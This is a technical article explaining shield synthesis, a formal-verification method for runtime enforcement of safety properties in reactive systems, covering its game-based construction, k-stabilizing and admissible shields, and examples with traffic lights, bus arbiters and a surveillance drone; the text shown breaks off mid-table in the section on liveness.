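# Shield Synthesis: Runtime Enforcement for Reactive Systems by Bloem, Könighofer and Colleagues

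## What problem was shield synthesis meant to solve, and what did it build on?

Shield synthesis is a technique from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what hardware and software will do. An algorithm takes a short list of safety rules and builds a small component, the shield, which sits at the output of a larger system. The shield reads the system's inputs and outputs and replaces any output that would break a rule. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Robert Könighofer of Graz University of Technology, together with Chao Wang, then at Virginia Tech, introduced the technique for digital hardware at the TACAS conference in 2015. A larger group extended it in a 2017 journal article.

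Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wrote *Shield Synthesis* for cases where engineers cannot prove that a design meets its requirements. The standard way to prove that a circuit meets a requirement is model checking, in which a program checks every state the design can reach. Each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, so the search may not finish on a large design. Model checking is also impossible when engineers lack the source code, as can happen with IP cores, the ready-made circuit blocks that chip makers buy from other firms. In either case, engineers may have good reason to trust the design but still need certainty about a few properties.

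The paper's example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. A real controller may synchronize with neighbouring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust its timing to the hour and the weather. These features don't need to be proven to work well, but the controller must never give both roads green at once, must keep both lights red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches, and must always include a step in which both are red before green passes from one road to the other.

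### Reactive systems and their properties

The controller is a reactive system, which must read an input and give an output at every time step, without end. The usual model is the Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ and an output function $\lambda$. In state $q$, on input $x$, the machine outputs $\lambda(q,x)$ and moves to $\delta(q,x)$. Both functions are defined for every state and input, so the machine can always give an output.

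Engineers often write requirements for such machines in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, according to Piterman's *Reactive Synthesis* (2022). LTL extends Boolean logic with a few operators that range over the steps of a run. In the examples below, $h$ means the highway light is green, $f$ means the farm road light is green, and $c$ means a car is waiting on the farm road.

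| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G (globally) | at every step from now on | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(h \wedge f)$: the roads never have green together |
| X (next) | at the next step | $\mathsf{G}(h \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\neg f)$: if the highway has green now, the farm road does not have it one step later |
| F (eventually) | at this step or some later one | $\mathsf{G}(c \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,f)$: a waiting car gets green sooner or later |
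| U (until) | one condition holds until another does, and the other does come true | $\neg f\ \mathsf{U}\ h$: the farm road stays red until the highway has had green |

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a property where every violating run has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The G and X examples are safety properties. The waiting car example is a liveness property, because green may still come however long the car has waited. Adding a deadline, such as "green within twenty steps", makes it a safety property, because twenty steps without green violate it whatever happens next.

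A safety automaton puts such rules into a form that an algorithm can use. It is a finite-state machine that changes state as it reads the inputs and outputs of a run. A run satisfies the specification if the automaton never leaves a given set of safe states. The crossing needs three safe states: highway green, both red, and farm road green. The automaton can move between the two green states only through "both red", and any forbidden combination of input and output sends it permanently to an error state.

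### Synthesis as a game

An automaton can check whether a run is good, but building a system that produces only good runs is harder because the system does not control its inputs. Bloem's lecture slides *Synthesis* illustrate this with an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. Suppose every request must get a grant in the same step and the clients must never hold grants together. Many runs in which the clients never make requests at the same time satisfy both rules, but no arbiter can satisfy them on every input, because both clients may make requests in the same step.

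Synthesis therefore treats the inputs as an opponent's moves. In a safety game, the environment chooses an input, the system responds with an output, and the pair determines the next state. The system wins if the play never leaves the safe states. Its winning region is the set of states from which it can win whatever the environment does. An algorithm can find this region by starting with all safe states and deleting any state where, for some input, every output leads outside the set. Each deletion may leave other states without a safe output, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. With suitable bookkeeping, this takes time linear in the number of states and edges, and the winning strategy depends only on the current state and input.

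The winning region allows a precise notion of error. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in *Shield synthesis*, call an output wrong if it takes the play out of the winning region. A wrong output need not break any rule on the spot. Suppose the crossing had a fourth rule, that green on the highway must last at least two steps. Switching the highway to green would then violate nothing at that moment, but an emergency vehicle might approach in the next step, when one rule would require red and another green. The switch to green would be the wrong output, a step before any visible violation. (Under the original three rules this cannot happen, since "both red" is always a legal answer.)

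Liveness requires a different winning condition. In a Büchi game, the system wins if the play visits a given set of accepting states infinitely often. The requirement that every request eventually gets a grant needs only two states, "nothing pending" and "request pending". Only "nothing pending" is accepting, so the system loses if it leaves a request pending for ever.

### From Church's problem to GR(1)

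Reactive synthesis means constructing a whole system from a logical specification, or finding out that no system satisfies it. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, began by asking why anyone should verify a program when a machine could produce a correct one from the start. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, traces the problem to the logician Alonzo Church in 1957. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 using a game between system and environment. Such a game needs determinism because each pair of moves must lead to exactly one next state. According to *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025), the crucial ingredient was a 1966 theorem of McNaughton, which turns nondeterministic automata over infinite runs into deterministic ones. The paper credits this theorem and Büchi and Landweber's solution with starting the field.

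The solution was of little practical use because its specifications were formulas of monadic second-order logic. When such a formula is translated to an automaton, each negation can add another exponential blowup, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the automaton's size. Finkbeiner quotes Larry Stockmeyer, who judged in 1974 that any attempt to find an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

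Pnueli and Roni Rosner returned to the problem in 1989 with LTL as the specification language. Their method translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, then determinizes it. Each step can cause exponential growth, so the method's complexity is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This was a great improvement on the 1969 solution, but Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues recall that it gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

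Their own answer, with Pnueli among the authors, was to restrict the language. A specification in generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), has the form

$$(\mathsf{GF}\,p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,p_m) \rightarrow (\mathsf{GF}\,q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,q_n).$$

If the environment makes each assumption $p_i$ true infinitely often, the system must make each guarantee $q_j$ true infinitely often. The user can supply further requirements as deterministic automata, which avoids both of the expensive translations. Solving the game takes on the order of $mnN^2$ symbolic steps, where $N$ is the number of states. $N$ is the product of the sizes of all the automata, so it can still grow exponentially with their number. But the method produced an arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus, an industrial component, while earlier work had handled only toy examples.

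### Enforcing a few properties instead of all of them

GR(1) reduced the computation that synthesis needs, but synthesis still required a complete specification, the second obstacle that Bloem and colleagues name in the shield paper. A synthesis algorithm may return any system that satisfies the formula, so it may get wrong anything the engineer forgot to specify. In Finkbeiner's example, an arbiter that must eventually answer every request and never grant both clients at once can ignore the requests and simply alternate its grants. The crossing is a worse case, because a controller that keeps both lights red for ever obeys all three rules. To exclude such solutions, the engineer must also specify how to manage traffic, which can be as hard as building the controller.

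A shield needs only the three rules because the design supplies everything else. The synthesis algorithm builds its game from the automata for the critical properties and doesn't use the design itself, so a design of a million gates is no harder to shield than one of a hundred. Relying on the design this way works only if the shield leaves the design's output unchanged whenever it can. A shield that always output "both red" would be correct but useless. Besides correctness, a shield must therefore satisfy minimum interference, which means that it should deviate from the design's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Unspecified behaviour then has a good chance of surviving, but this isn't guaranteed.

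How much this saves depends on how few and simple the critical properties are. Bloem and colleagues argue from experience, without measurements, that they are usually few and simple, often just conditions on a single time step. The game still grows quickly with the automata used to build it.

They propose several uses for shields. When model checking cannot prove a property, a shield can enforce it. A shield around a third-party core can enforce the assumptions that the rest of the chip makes about the core's interface. In certification, an assessor could check the shield, or the synthesis procedure, against the critical requirements instead of examining the design. Because the shield does not depend on the design's internals, a later change to the design would not invalidate that check. They argue for this last use but do not test it on a certification case, and an assessor would still have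 to be satisfied that the automaton captures the intended requirement. Könighofer and colleagues later extended the motivation beyond chips to pre-compiled software libraries, hardware faults, and systems that keep changing through machine learning after their release and that nobody can fully model in advance.

### Why existing monitors did not fit

By 2015, security researchers had spent years studying how to correct a system while it runs, mostly for software, under the name of runtime enforcement. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. He proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties, because they have access only to the past of a single run, so the reason for stopping must already be present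 in a finite initial part of that run.

Terminating a circuit does not help when it has to drive a pair of traffic lights at the next clock tick. Schneider had met a version of this difficulty with the policy that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The policy is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Stopping works if the policy counts execution steps instead, but clocked hardware is like the case with seconds. Schneider also considered replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one, as a shield does, and concluded that this option would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. That settled his question, but it left open which replacement to choose when several are legal and each affects later steps differently. Much of the work in shield synthesis goes into that choice.

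In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) used a more flexible monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can hold back a sequence of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the sequence proves legal. This lets it enforce some non-safety properties, such as the requirement that only complete transactions take effect. They note that a monitor cannot hold back an email if the program then waits for the reply, or any action whose effect depends on when it happens. Every output of a clocked circuit depends on timing in this way. The same objection applies to the enforcers in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2012), which store actions in a buffer until they are known to be safe.

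Bloem and colleagues therefore set stricter requirements. A shield cannot halt, and it cannot insert or delete a time step. It has to correct a bad output in the same step it appears, without knowing later inputs. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) imposes the same restrictions on enforcers for synchronous programs, but also lets them edit inputs before they reach the system.

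### What came from robust synthesis

For the algorithm, the authors drew on a method for synthesizing robust systems that Bloem and both Könighofers had published with five co-authors in 2014. The method addresses a weakness of specifications that take the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". Once the environment breaks an assumption, the implication is true whatever the system does, so an ordinary synthesized system may do anything. A robust system keeps satisfying as many of its properties as it can.

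In shield synthesis, the design is the unreliable component, and the shield must keep its own deviations in proportion to the design's violations. The 2015 method aims to do this using only safety games. It produces an add-on for any design, whereas the 2014 method produces a complete design. The two methods also handle errors differently. After a forbidden output, a monitor must choose the automaton state from which to continue checking, and the right choice is unclear because several legal outputs could have replaced the forbidden one. The 2014 method relied on heuristics and advice from the user to make this choice. The shield algorithm tracks all the candidate states at once, so it does not reject a later output because of a wrong guess.

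Another result of 2014, by Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu, also uses a number $k$ in its guarantee. They studied systems with GR(1) specifications whose environment occasionally violates its assumptions. Their systems are $k$-resilient, meaning that they tolerate bursts of up to $k$ such violations. Bloem and colleagues use $k$ to limit the length of the recovery rather than the number of errors. After a wrong output, a $k$-stabilizing shield may deviate from the design for at most $k$ consecutive steps.

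## How is a k-stabilizing shield defined and built?

A shield is itself a Mealy machine. At each step it reads the design's input together with the design's output, and its own output takes the place of the design's. Let $D \circ S$ stand for a design $D$ with the shield $S$ attached, and let $\varphi$ be the safety specification. In their 2017 article, Könighofer and colleagues call $S$ a shield if it meets two conditions:

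1. Correctness: for every design $D$, the combined system $D \circ S$ satisfies $\varphi$.
2. No unnecessary deviation: for every design and every trace that is not wrong, $S(\sigma_I \,\|\, \sigma_O) = \sigma_O$. Here a trace is the sequence of inputs $\sigma_I$ paired with the design's outputs $\sigma_O$, so the shield must leave the outputs unchanged.

A trace becomes wrong at the first output that leaves the winning region, and it stays wrong from then on. The second condition therefore requires nothing after the first error. A machine could meet both conditions by copying the design until that error and then keeping the lights red on both roads at a crossing forever. The definition uses $k$ to add a requirement about recovery.

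### The 2015 framework

The original definition tried to cover the time before and after an error with a single inequality. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues used two distance functions. The output distance $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how far the shield's outputs differ from the design's, and it must grow with every step in which they differ. The violation distance $d_{\text{viol}}$ measures how badly the design's trace violates the specification, and it is zero for any trace that satisfies it. The shield's own trace must have violation distance zero, and the shield must also satisfy

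$$d_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma_O,\ S(\sigma_I \,\|\, \sigma_O)\big)\ \le\ d_{\text{viol}}\big(\varphi,\ \sigma_I \,\|\, \sigma_O\big),$$

so that small violations justify only small deviations. Different choices of the two functions give different notions of minimum interference.

The framework also lets engineers list properties they already know the design satisfies. A "generic" shield has to work only for designs with those properties, so it can be smaller. The list was empty in all the experiments, and the 2017 definition drops it.

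An example from the same paper conflicts with the inequality. Suppose an output bit should copy an input bit, and after a mismatch, a 1 on the input leads to the error state. The shield must correct the mismatch at once because it cannot control later inputs. But if the input then stays at 0, the design's uncorrected trace does not violate the specification. Its violation distance is zero, so the correction that the shield has already made breaks the inequality.

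For k-stabilizing shields, *Shield Synthesis: Runtime Enforcement for Reactive Systems* avoids this with functions that assign zero distance to deviations during a recovery phase and infinite distance to any others. This gives the intended result but breaks the paper's own rule that the output distance grows with every deviation. The 2017 definition doesn't have this conflict. It depends only on whether the trace has left the winning region, which the shield can determine at the moment of the output. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) already used this simpler definition when it was presented at a conference in 2016.

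### Choosing a replacement

Some rules concern only a single step, and a shield for them needs no memory. Two of the rules for the 2015 crossing are of this kind: the ban on double green and the rule for emergency vehicles. If $p$ is the emergency signal, and $h$ and $f$ mean green on the highway and the farm road, the whole shield is

$$h' = \neg p \wedge h, \qquad f' = \neg p \wedge \neg h \wedge f.$$

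When both roads have a green light, the shield keeps only the highway's green. Giving only the farm road a green light, or making both lights red, would have worked equally well, because neither rule connects one step with the next.

The choice matters once a rule spans several steps. The 2017 article uses the same kind of crossing without the emergency rule. The output gr means green for the first road and red for the second. The specification forbids gg and requires rr between gr and rg. The three safe states are now F (the first road has green), S (the second road has green) and N (neither has green), and all three belong to the winning region.

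Suppose the controller sends rr, gg, gr, gr, rr. The article compares two shields:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

Both shields obey the rules. Shield A replaces gg with rg, which gives the second road green. When the controller then sends gr, the shield has to insert rr first, so it deviates twice. Shield B replaces gg with rr and deviates once.

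With hindsight, gr would have worked as well as rr. But the shield has to choose at step 2, before it knows what the controller will send at step 3:

| Replacement for gg | State of the lights | Outputs the shield can pass on next |
|---|---|---|
| rr | N | rr, gr, rg |
| gr | F | rr, gr |
| rg | S | rr, rg |

Only rr allows every legal continuation. The same holds for errors in states F and S, so a shield that replaces every wrong output with rr never has to deviate after the step in which the error occurs.

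### The k-stabilization guarantee

The 2017 definition treats errors as transmission faults. The design intends some correct trace, and faults replace some of its outputs with wrong ones. Let $E$ be the set of steps where this happens. The shield has access only to the damaged trace. It k-stabilizes the intended trace if, whatever the faults, its own output satisfies $\varphi$ and every step $j$ in which it deviates has an error shortly before it or at the same step:

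$$0 \le j - i < k \quad \text{for some } i \in E.$$

A k-stabilizing shield does this for every intended trace. The inequality above follows the article's wording, which allows $k$ consecutive steps "including the current step". The printed formula, $j - i \le k$, would allow one more step. Under the article's wording, Shield B's run fits $k = 1$ and Shield A's needs $k = 2$.

The guarantee has to cover every intended trace because a wrong output doesn't determine which correct output was intended. After gg in state N, the intended output may have been rr, gr or rg, and the controller's later outputs will fit whichever it was. Any replacement is in effect a guess. If the guess is wrong, the shield may have to alter later outputs that were correct, and $k$ limits how long that can last.

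### Monitoring the design after an error

The algorithm first combines the automata for the separate properties into one and computes its winning region $W$. It then builds a violation monitor, which follows the design's outputs and detects errors. After a wrong output, it keeps a set of candidate states. Computer scientists call this a subset construction, because each state of the new automaton is a set of states of the old one. Two rules update the current set $u$:

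- If the output is correct from at least one state in $u$, the monitor drops the states from which it is wrong and moves the others forward.
- If the output is wrong from every state in $u$, the monitor registers an error. The new set contains every state in $W$ that the design could have reached from a state in $u$ with a different output, given the current input.

When the set for the crossing is {F}, the output gg is wrong. The controller could correctly have sent gr or rr, so the set becomes {F,N}. A second gg is wrong from both states. Correct outputs from F and N together lead to all three states, so the set becomes {F,N,S}. If rr comes next, it is correct from all three states and always leads to N, so the set shrinks to {N}. The text of the 2017 article mistakenly gives {F} here, which would follow from gr. In the 2015 paper's table for its own crossing, rr leads to "both red" from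 every set, which confirms the correction.

The 2015 paper describes this approach as "innocent until proved guilty". Suppose the set is {F,N} and the controller sends rg. This would be a second error from F, but it is legal from N, so the monitor drops F and registers no error. If the monitor had kept only F after the first error, it would have counted rg as wrong and allowed the shield to alter it, although the controller may have made only one mistake. The paper also mentions a more lenient variant that continues from all states after an error, instead of only those that a legal output could have reached. That variant would register fewer errors, so the shield would have fewer occasions to deviate.

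Being lenient towards the design does not weaken safety, because the algorithm tracks the shield's own outputs with a separate copy of the specification automaton. These outputs must be correct whatever the violation monitor assumes.

### The safety game

The game also includes a flag $d$, which becomes true at a wrong output and stays true until the recovery phase ends. The shield ends this phase through an additional output $z$, which only the monitor uses. Finally, a deviation monitor with two states, $t_0$ and $t_1$, records whether the shield's last output agreed with the design's or differed.

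A state of the game thus combines the candidate set $u$, the flag $d$, the deviation monitor's state $t$, and the state $q$ that the shield's own outputs have reached. In each round, the opponent chooses both the input and the design's output, and the shield responds. The algorithm needs no model of the design, because the opponent may choose any output that any design could give. A state is safe if

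$$q \in W \quad \text{and} \quad (d = \text{false} \ \Rightarrow\ t = t_0).$$

The first part enforces the specification, and the second allows deviations only during a recovery phase. Any winning strategy is a shield under the 2017 definition, but after a single error it could leave $d$ true and deviate forever.

### From one game per k to a single game

The 2015 algorithm limits recovery with a counter instead of the flag. A wrong output sets the counter to $k$, and each later step lowers it by one. The shield may deviate only while the counter is above zero. The algorithm starts with $k = 1$ and increases $k$ by one until it finds a winning strategy.

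For the two-road crossing, $k = 1$ is enough. After gg in state N, the shield may deviate for one step and must then pass on any legal output. If it replaced gg with rg, the opponent would send gr and win, because the shield could neither pass on gr nor change it. Replacing gg with rr avoids this, because the shield could then pass on any legal output that came next.

When there is no winning strategy for some $k$, the algorithm does not determine whether a larger $k$ would work, and for some specifications no finite $k$ does. Bloem and colleagues outlined a way to decide whether any finite $k$ works with a single Büchi game in an appendix to the extended version of the 2015 paper, and the later papers adopted it. The 2017 version first solves the safety game and keeps every safe move instead of choosing one per situation. It then solves a Büchi game restricted to those moves, which the shield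 wins if $d$ is false infinitely often.

This condition does not bound the length of recovery phases. In the appendix's example, successive phases could take two, four, and eight steps, and the shield would still win. But such a strategy needs infinite memory, and the algorithm returns one whose response depends only on the current game state and the opponent's move. If a recovery phase passed through the same game state twice, the opponent could repeat its moves to prolong the phase forever, and the strategy would not be winning. Therefore, no recovery phase can last more steps than there are game states.

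The algorithm finds the exact length by solving the game with attractors, which are sets of states from which the shield can force the end of the recovery phase within a given number of steps. The smallest such number is the state's attractor number. At the crossing, replacing gg with rr leads to a state with attractor number 1, because the phase can end at the next legal output. Replacing it with rg leads to attractor number 2, because the controller may send gr, and the shield must then insert rr before it can end the phase. The shield deviates in the step of the error but not in the step that ends the phase, so the attractor number after an error equals the greatest number of steps for which the shield may have to deviate. If the shield always chooses the replacement with the lowest number, the highest number that any single error can lead to is the smallest possible $k$.

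The 2017 article states this as a theorem about a winning strategy in the Büchi game, but it doesn't hold for every winning strategy. For example, a shield that behaves like Shield A also ends every recovery phase, so it wins the same game with $k = 2$. The theorem requires the strategy that follows the lowest attractor numbers. The 2015 appendix makes a weaker claim. It reads a value of $k$ off the computation and suggests using the safety games to look for a smaller one.

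Another gap in the game as printed in 2017 is that a controller can keep $d$ true forever by sending gg at every step, so no shield can win even at the two-road crossing. The winning condition has to make an exception for such runs, as the article's variant with a fail-safe mode does by counting them as won.

### What synthesis costs

For a fixed $k$, the 2015 paper gives the running time as

$$O\big(k^2 \cdot 2^{2|R|} \cdot |V|^4 \cdot |R|^2\big).$$

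Here $|R|$ is the number of states in the combined automaton for the properties that the shield must enforce, and $|V|$ is the same count for the properties that engineers already know to hold. The factor $2^{|R|}$ comes from the subset construction, since a set of $|R|$ states has $2^{|R|}$ subsets. It is squared because the time to solve a safety game grows with the number of edges, and a game with $x$ states has at most $x^2$ edges, counting parallel edges as one.

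The 2017 article prints a bound of $O(|Q|^3 \cdot 2^{|Q|})$ for the Büchi method, where $|Q|$ is the number of states in the combined specification automaton. Its own proof gives a larger one. The game has at most $m = 4 \cdot |Q| \cdot 2^{|Q|}$ states and $m^2$ edges, and solving a Büchi game takes time proportional to the product of the two, or $m^3$. The bound should therefore be

$$O\big(|Q|^3 \cdot 2^{3|Q|}\big).$$

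For ten states, the printed formula gives about a million and the corrected one about a trillion. Humphrey and colleagues print an even lower bound, $O(2^{|Q|})$, although their game has almost the same number of states. The Büchi method's advantage is that it determines whether any finite $k$ exists, but its corrected worst-case bound is worse than the 2015 bound for a single safety game.

All these bounds depend on the properties, not on the size of the design, but $|R|$ and $|Q|$ are products of the sizes of the individual automata. Ten properties with two states each can give 1,024 combined states, from which the subset construction could in principle produce $2^{1024}$ sets. A rule about a single step adds little, because its automaton needs only one safe state. Many sets also never arise in practice. At the two-road crossing, the monitor can reach only six of the seven non-empty sets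 of safe states. It never reaches {F,S} because every set that follows an error includes N, since rr could always have been the intended output.

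## What can a shield promise when recovery cannot be guaranteed?

For some specifications, no shield can limit its deviations to a fixed number of steps after an error. Bloem and colleagues show this in the appendix to their 2015 paper with a specification that has no inputs and two output bits, $o_1$ and $o_2$. A design must either send $o_1 = 1$ and $o_2 = 0$ forever, or keep $o_1$ at 0 forever, with any values for $o_2$. The specification is realizable because a design that always sends two zeros satisfies it.

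Suppose the design starts by sending 11. Neither option allows this, so the shield must replace it, and any legal replacement commits the shield to one of the options:

| Shield's replacement for 11 | What the shield may send afterwards | What the design can send afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | only 10 | 00 forever |
| 00 or 01 | only 00 or 01 | 10 forever |

In both rows, the design makes only one error, but the shield has to deviate at every later step, so no value of $k$ is large enough. The design's later outputs are what it would have sent if it had followed the other option from the start. After the error, the violation monitor keeps both options as candidates, so it does not count these outputs as errors.

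At the two-road crossing, the shield could avoid this problem by sending "both red", which left every legal continuation open. Here, no legal output keeps both options open.

### Repeated errors

The 2015 guarantee also assumes that errors are rare. If a second error occurs while the recovery counter is still above one, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer limits its deviations. A 1-stabilizing shield cannot enter this mode, because it deviates only in the step where the error occurs. Bloem and colleagues accepted the assumption that errors are rare because it makes a $k$-stabilizing shield more likely to exist.

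In *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (2016), Wu, Zeng and Wang objected that a brief disturbance can cause several errors in a row. A shield in fail-safe mode may then keep changing correct outputs long after the disturbance has passed. For example, a shield on a bus arbiter could refuse all requests from then on, which would still prevent two clients from holding the bus at once. Wang was also an author of the original shield paper.

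Their example has one input bit, two output bits and two safe states, A and B. When the input is 0, the output 11 is forbidden in both states. In state B, 00 is also forbidden, whatever the input. The trace below starts in state B, and the input stays at 0:

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 2-stabilizing shield | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
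| Burst-error shield | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The second error puts the 2-stabilizing shield into fail-safe mode, where it sends 01 from then on. The new shield returns to the design's outputs at step 5.

The new algorithm has no recovery counter and no fail-safe mode. Like the 2015 algorithm, it tracks a set of candidate states for the design. If an output is legal from only some of the candidates, the 2015 monitor drops the others. The new algorithm treats the output as a possible error and adds the states that the design could have reached with a legal output. The new shield must still copy any output that is legal from every candidate, but after an error it treats more outputs as possible errors than the 2015 shield does.

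However, the example understates what the older method can do. Wu and colleagues state that no 1-stabilizing shield exists for this specification, but replacing 11 with 10 instead of 01 gives one. On input 0, the output 10 leads to state A, which allows everything that state B allows, and any output allowed in both states leads to the same next state from either. A shield that always made this replacement would never have to deviate after the step in which the error occurs, and it could not enter fail-safe mode. The objection applies only to specifications that need a $k$ of at least 2.

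The experiments include many of these. Wu and colleagues synthesized both kinds of shield for 27 specifications. Fifteen were sets of rules for ARM's AMBA bus arbiter. The others came from a Toyota engine benchmark, an engine and brake controller, a traffic light, and common LTL patterns with deadlines added.

- The older shields could not handle bursts for 14 specifications, all of them for the bus arbiter. In four cases they needed at least one more step before they could take another error, and in ten cases at least two. The new shields handled bursts in all 27 cases.
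- For those 14 specifications, the new shields had between 0.8 and 3.8 times as many states as the old ones. Synthesis was sometimes faster and sometimes slower.
- For the other 13 specifications, the older shields already handled bursts. Ten of the new shields were the same size as the old ones, but three were much larger. The largest had 27,338 states instead of 753, and its synthesis took 1,414.5 seconds instead of 6.3.

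One of these results conflicts with later work. Könighofer and colleagues found in 2017 that no $k$-stabilizing shield exists for a set of arbiter rules, but Wu and colleagues report an older shield with 101 states for the same rules. Both can be right only if the two groups encoded the rules differently.

The burst-error method also sets no limit on the length of a recovery. Pandya and Wakankar point out in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) that it minimizes deviation only one step at a time. In the example above, 01 and 10 both differ from 11 by one bit, so this measure cannot distinguish them. If the shield sends 01 and the design then sends 00, the shield has to deviate again. Their own method minimizes the total deviation over the next $H$ steps, averaged over all possible inputs. Setting $H = 0$ gives the burst-error shield. They concede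 that treating inputs as random is simplistic. Their method can also combine this look-ahead with a strict limit such as $k$-stabilization.

The 2015 paper had already sketched a simpler remedy, resetting the counter to $k$ after a second error instead of entering fail-safe mode. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues made shields without a fail-safe mode the standard version and kept the mode as an option. The mode's advantage is that a single fail-safe state replaces the candidate sets the monitor would otherwise need after repeated errors. For one LTL pattern with a deadline of twelve steps, the shield with the mode took 5.4 seconds to synthesize and had 2,901 logic gates, compared with 168 seconds and 49,840 gates without it. On most of the other patterns, synthesis times differed little, and some shields were smaller without the mode.

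### Admissible shields

None of these changes helps when a single error can cause endless deviation. Humphrey and colleagues ran into this problem with a surveillance drone. A human operator gives high-level orders, such as "monitor this location", and planning software turns them into a sequence of waypoints for the autopilot. The operator and planner together are the design, and the shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot.

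The drone must obey six rules. It may fly only between directly connected waypoints, may not stay where communication is unreliable, and must leave a restricted zone within two steps. It may visit places on an adversary's path at most once in any three steps. It must respond to a ground sensor within seven steps and reach its landing site within ten steps of a low-battery warning.

Suppose the operator orders the drone to monitor waypoint 12, which lies in the restricted zone:

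| Planner's command | Shield's command |
|---|---|
| 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 12 (stay there) | 15 |
| 13 | 14 |
| 12 | 15 |

The planner's third command would keep the drone in the zone too long, so the shield sends it to waypoint 15. The planner keeps planning as if the drone were at 12. When the operator next orders a flight to 13, the drone cannot get there directly from 15, so the shield sends it to 14 on the way. By then, the operator may want the drone back at 12. The last two rows can repeat forever, so no finite $k$ exists.

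Humphrey and colleagues describe a ground station that receives the drone's actual position, which a planner could use to correct its route. But the synthesis algorithm cannot assume that the planner does so, because a shield has to work with any design.

The endless chase is possible but unlikely, since the operator and planner are not trying to keep the drone out of step. If the drone is at 14 and the operator orders it to stay at 13, the planner repeats the command "13". The shield can then send the drone to 13, and the deviation ends. An admissible shield is designed to take such opportunities. It treats the design in one of two ways, depending on the state of the game:

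- **Adversarial case:** If the shield can force the recovery phase to end whatever the design does, it does so within the smallest guaranteed number of steps.
- **Cooperative case:** If it cannot force an end, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery for at least some future inputs and outputs of the design.

The term "admissible" comes from game theory. Here, one strategy dominates another if it never takes longer to end the recovery phase, whatever the opponent does, and ends it sooner from at least one state against at least one opponent strategy. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it.

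The algorithm builds the same Büchi game as for a $k$-stabilizing shield, but solves it in three steps:

1. It computes the states from which the shield can force recovery phases to end, together with a winning strategy for those states.
2. In those states, it deletes every move that does not belong to the winning strategy. The shield therefore cannot give up a guaranteed recovery for one that might be faster but depends on the design's help. All other states keep their moves.
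3. It solves the remaining game as if the shield also chose the inputs and the design's outputs. This gives the smallest number of steps in which recovery could end with the design's help.

How much the cooperative case helps depends on the specification. In the example with two output bits, an admissible shield has to guess which option was intended. It recovers at the next step if it guesses correctly, but otherwise it can never recover, whatever legal outputs the design produces. In the drone example, the shield has more chances to recover, because it can catch up whenever the planner stays at a waypoint for several steps or returns to an earlier one. Admissible shields also keep trying to recover after repeated errors.

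Humphrey and colleagues tested the method on the original map of 15 waypoints, a reduced map of 8, and a map of 31 that essentially duplicates the original. They synthesized shields for 20 combinations of map and rules:

| Waypoints | States in the specification | Steps to recover with the design's help | Synthesis time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9–55 | 3–4 | 0.52–17 |
| 15 | 16–115 | 5–7 | 12–690 |
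| 31 | 32–38 | 6 | 122–238 |

The rules affect synthesis time as much as the size of the map does. The slowest case took 690 seconds and used only two rules on the 15-waypoint map, one about connected waypoints and one about returning to the landing site. The second rule requires the automaton to count up to ten steps, and the combined specification had 115 states. No experiment used more than four of the six rules. The recovery times are best cases that assume a helpful design, and the experiments did not measure how often a real operator and planner would allow the shield to recover.

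### Liveness

All these shields enforce safety properties. They cannot enforce liveness properties in the same way, because no finite run violates a liveness property. As Könighofer and colleagues explain, a shield that deviates only when necessary would therefore never intervene.

They therefore set the more modest goal of preserving certain liveness properties if the design already satisfies them. An ordinary shield can destroy these properties even if each of its corrections is legal and as short as possible.

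Their example is an arbiter that receives requests $r$ and grants two resources through the outputs $a_1$ and $a_2$. It grants each resource infinitely often, so it satisfies both $\mathsf{GF}\,a_1$ and $\mathsf{GF}\,a_2$. The safety rule requires the arbiter to answer certain requests at once with exactly one of the two resources. The arbiter breaks this rule by granting both:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
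|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | no | yes | no | yes |
| Arbiter grants | nothing | 1 and 2 | nothing | 1 and 2 |
| Shield grants | nothing | 2 | nothing | 2 |

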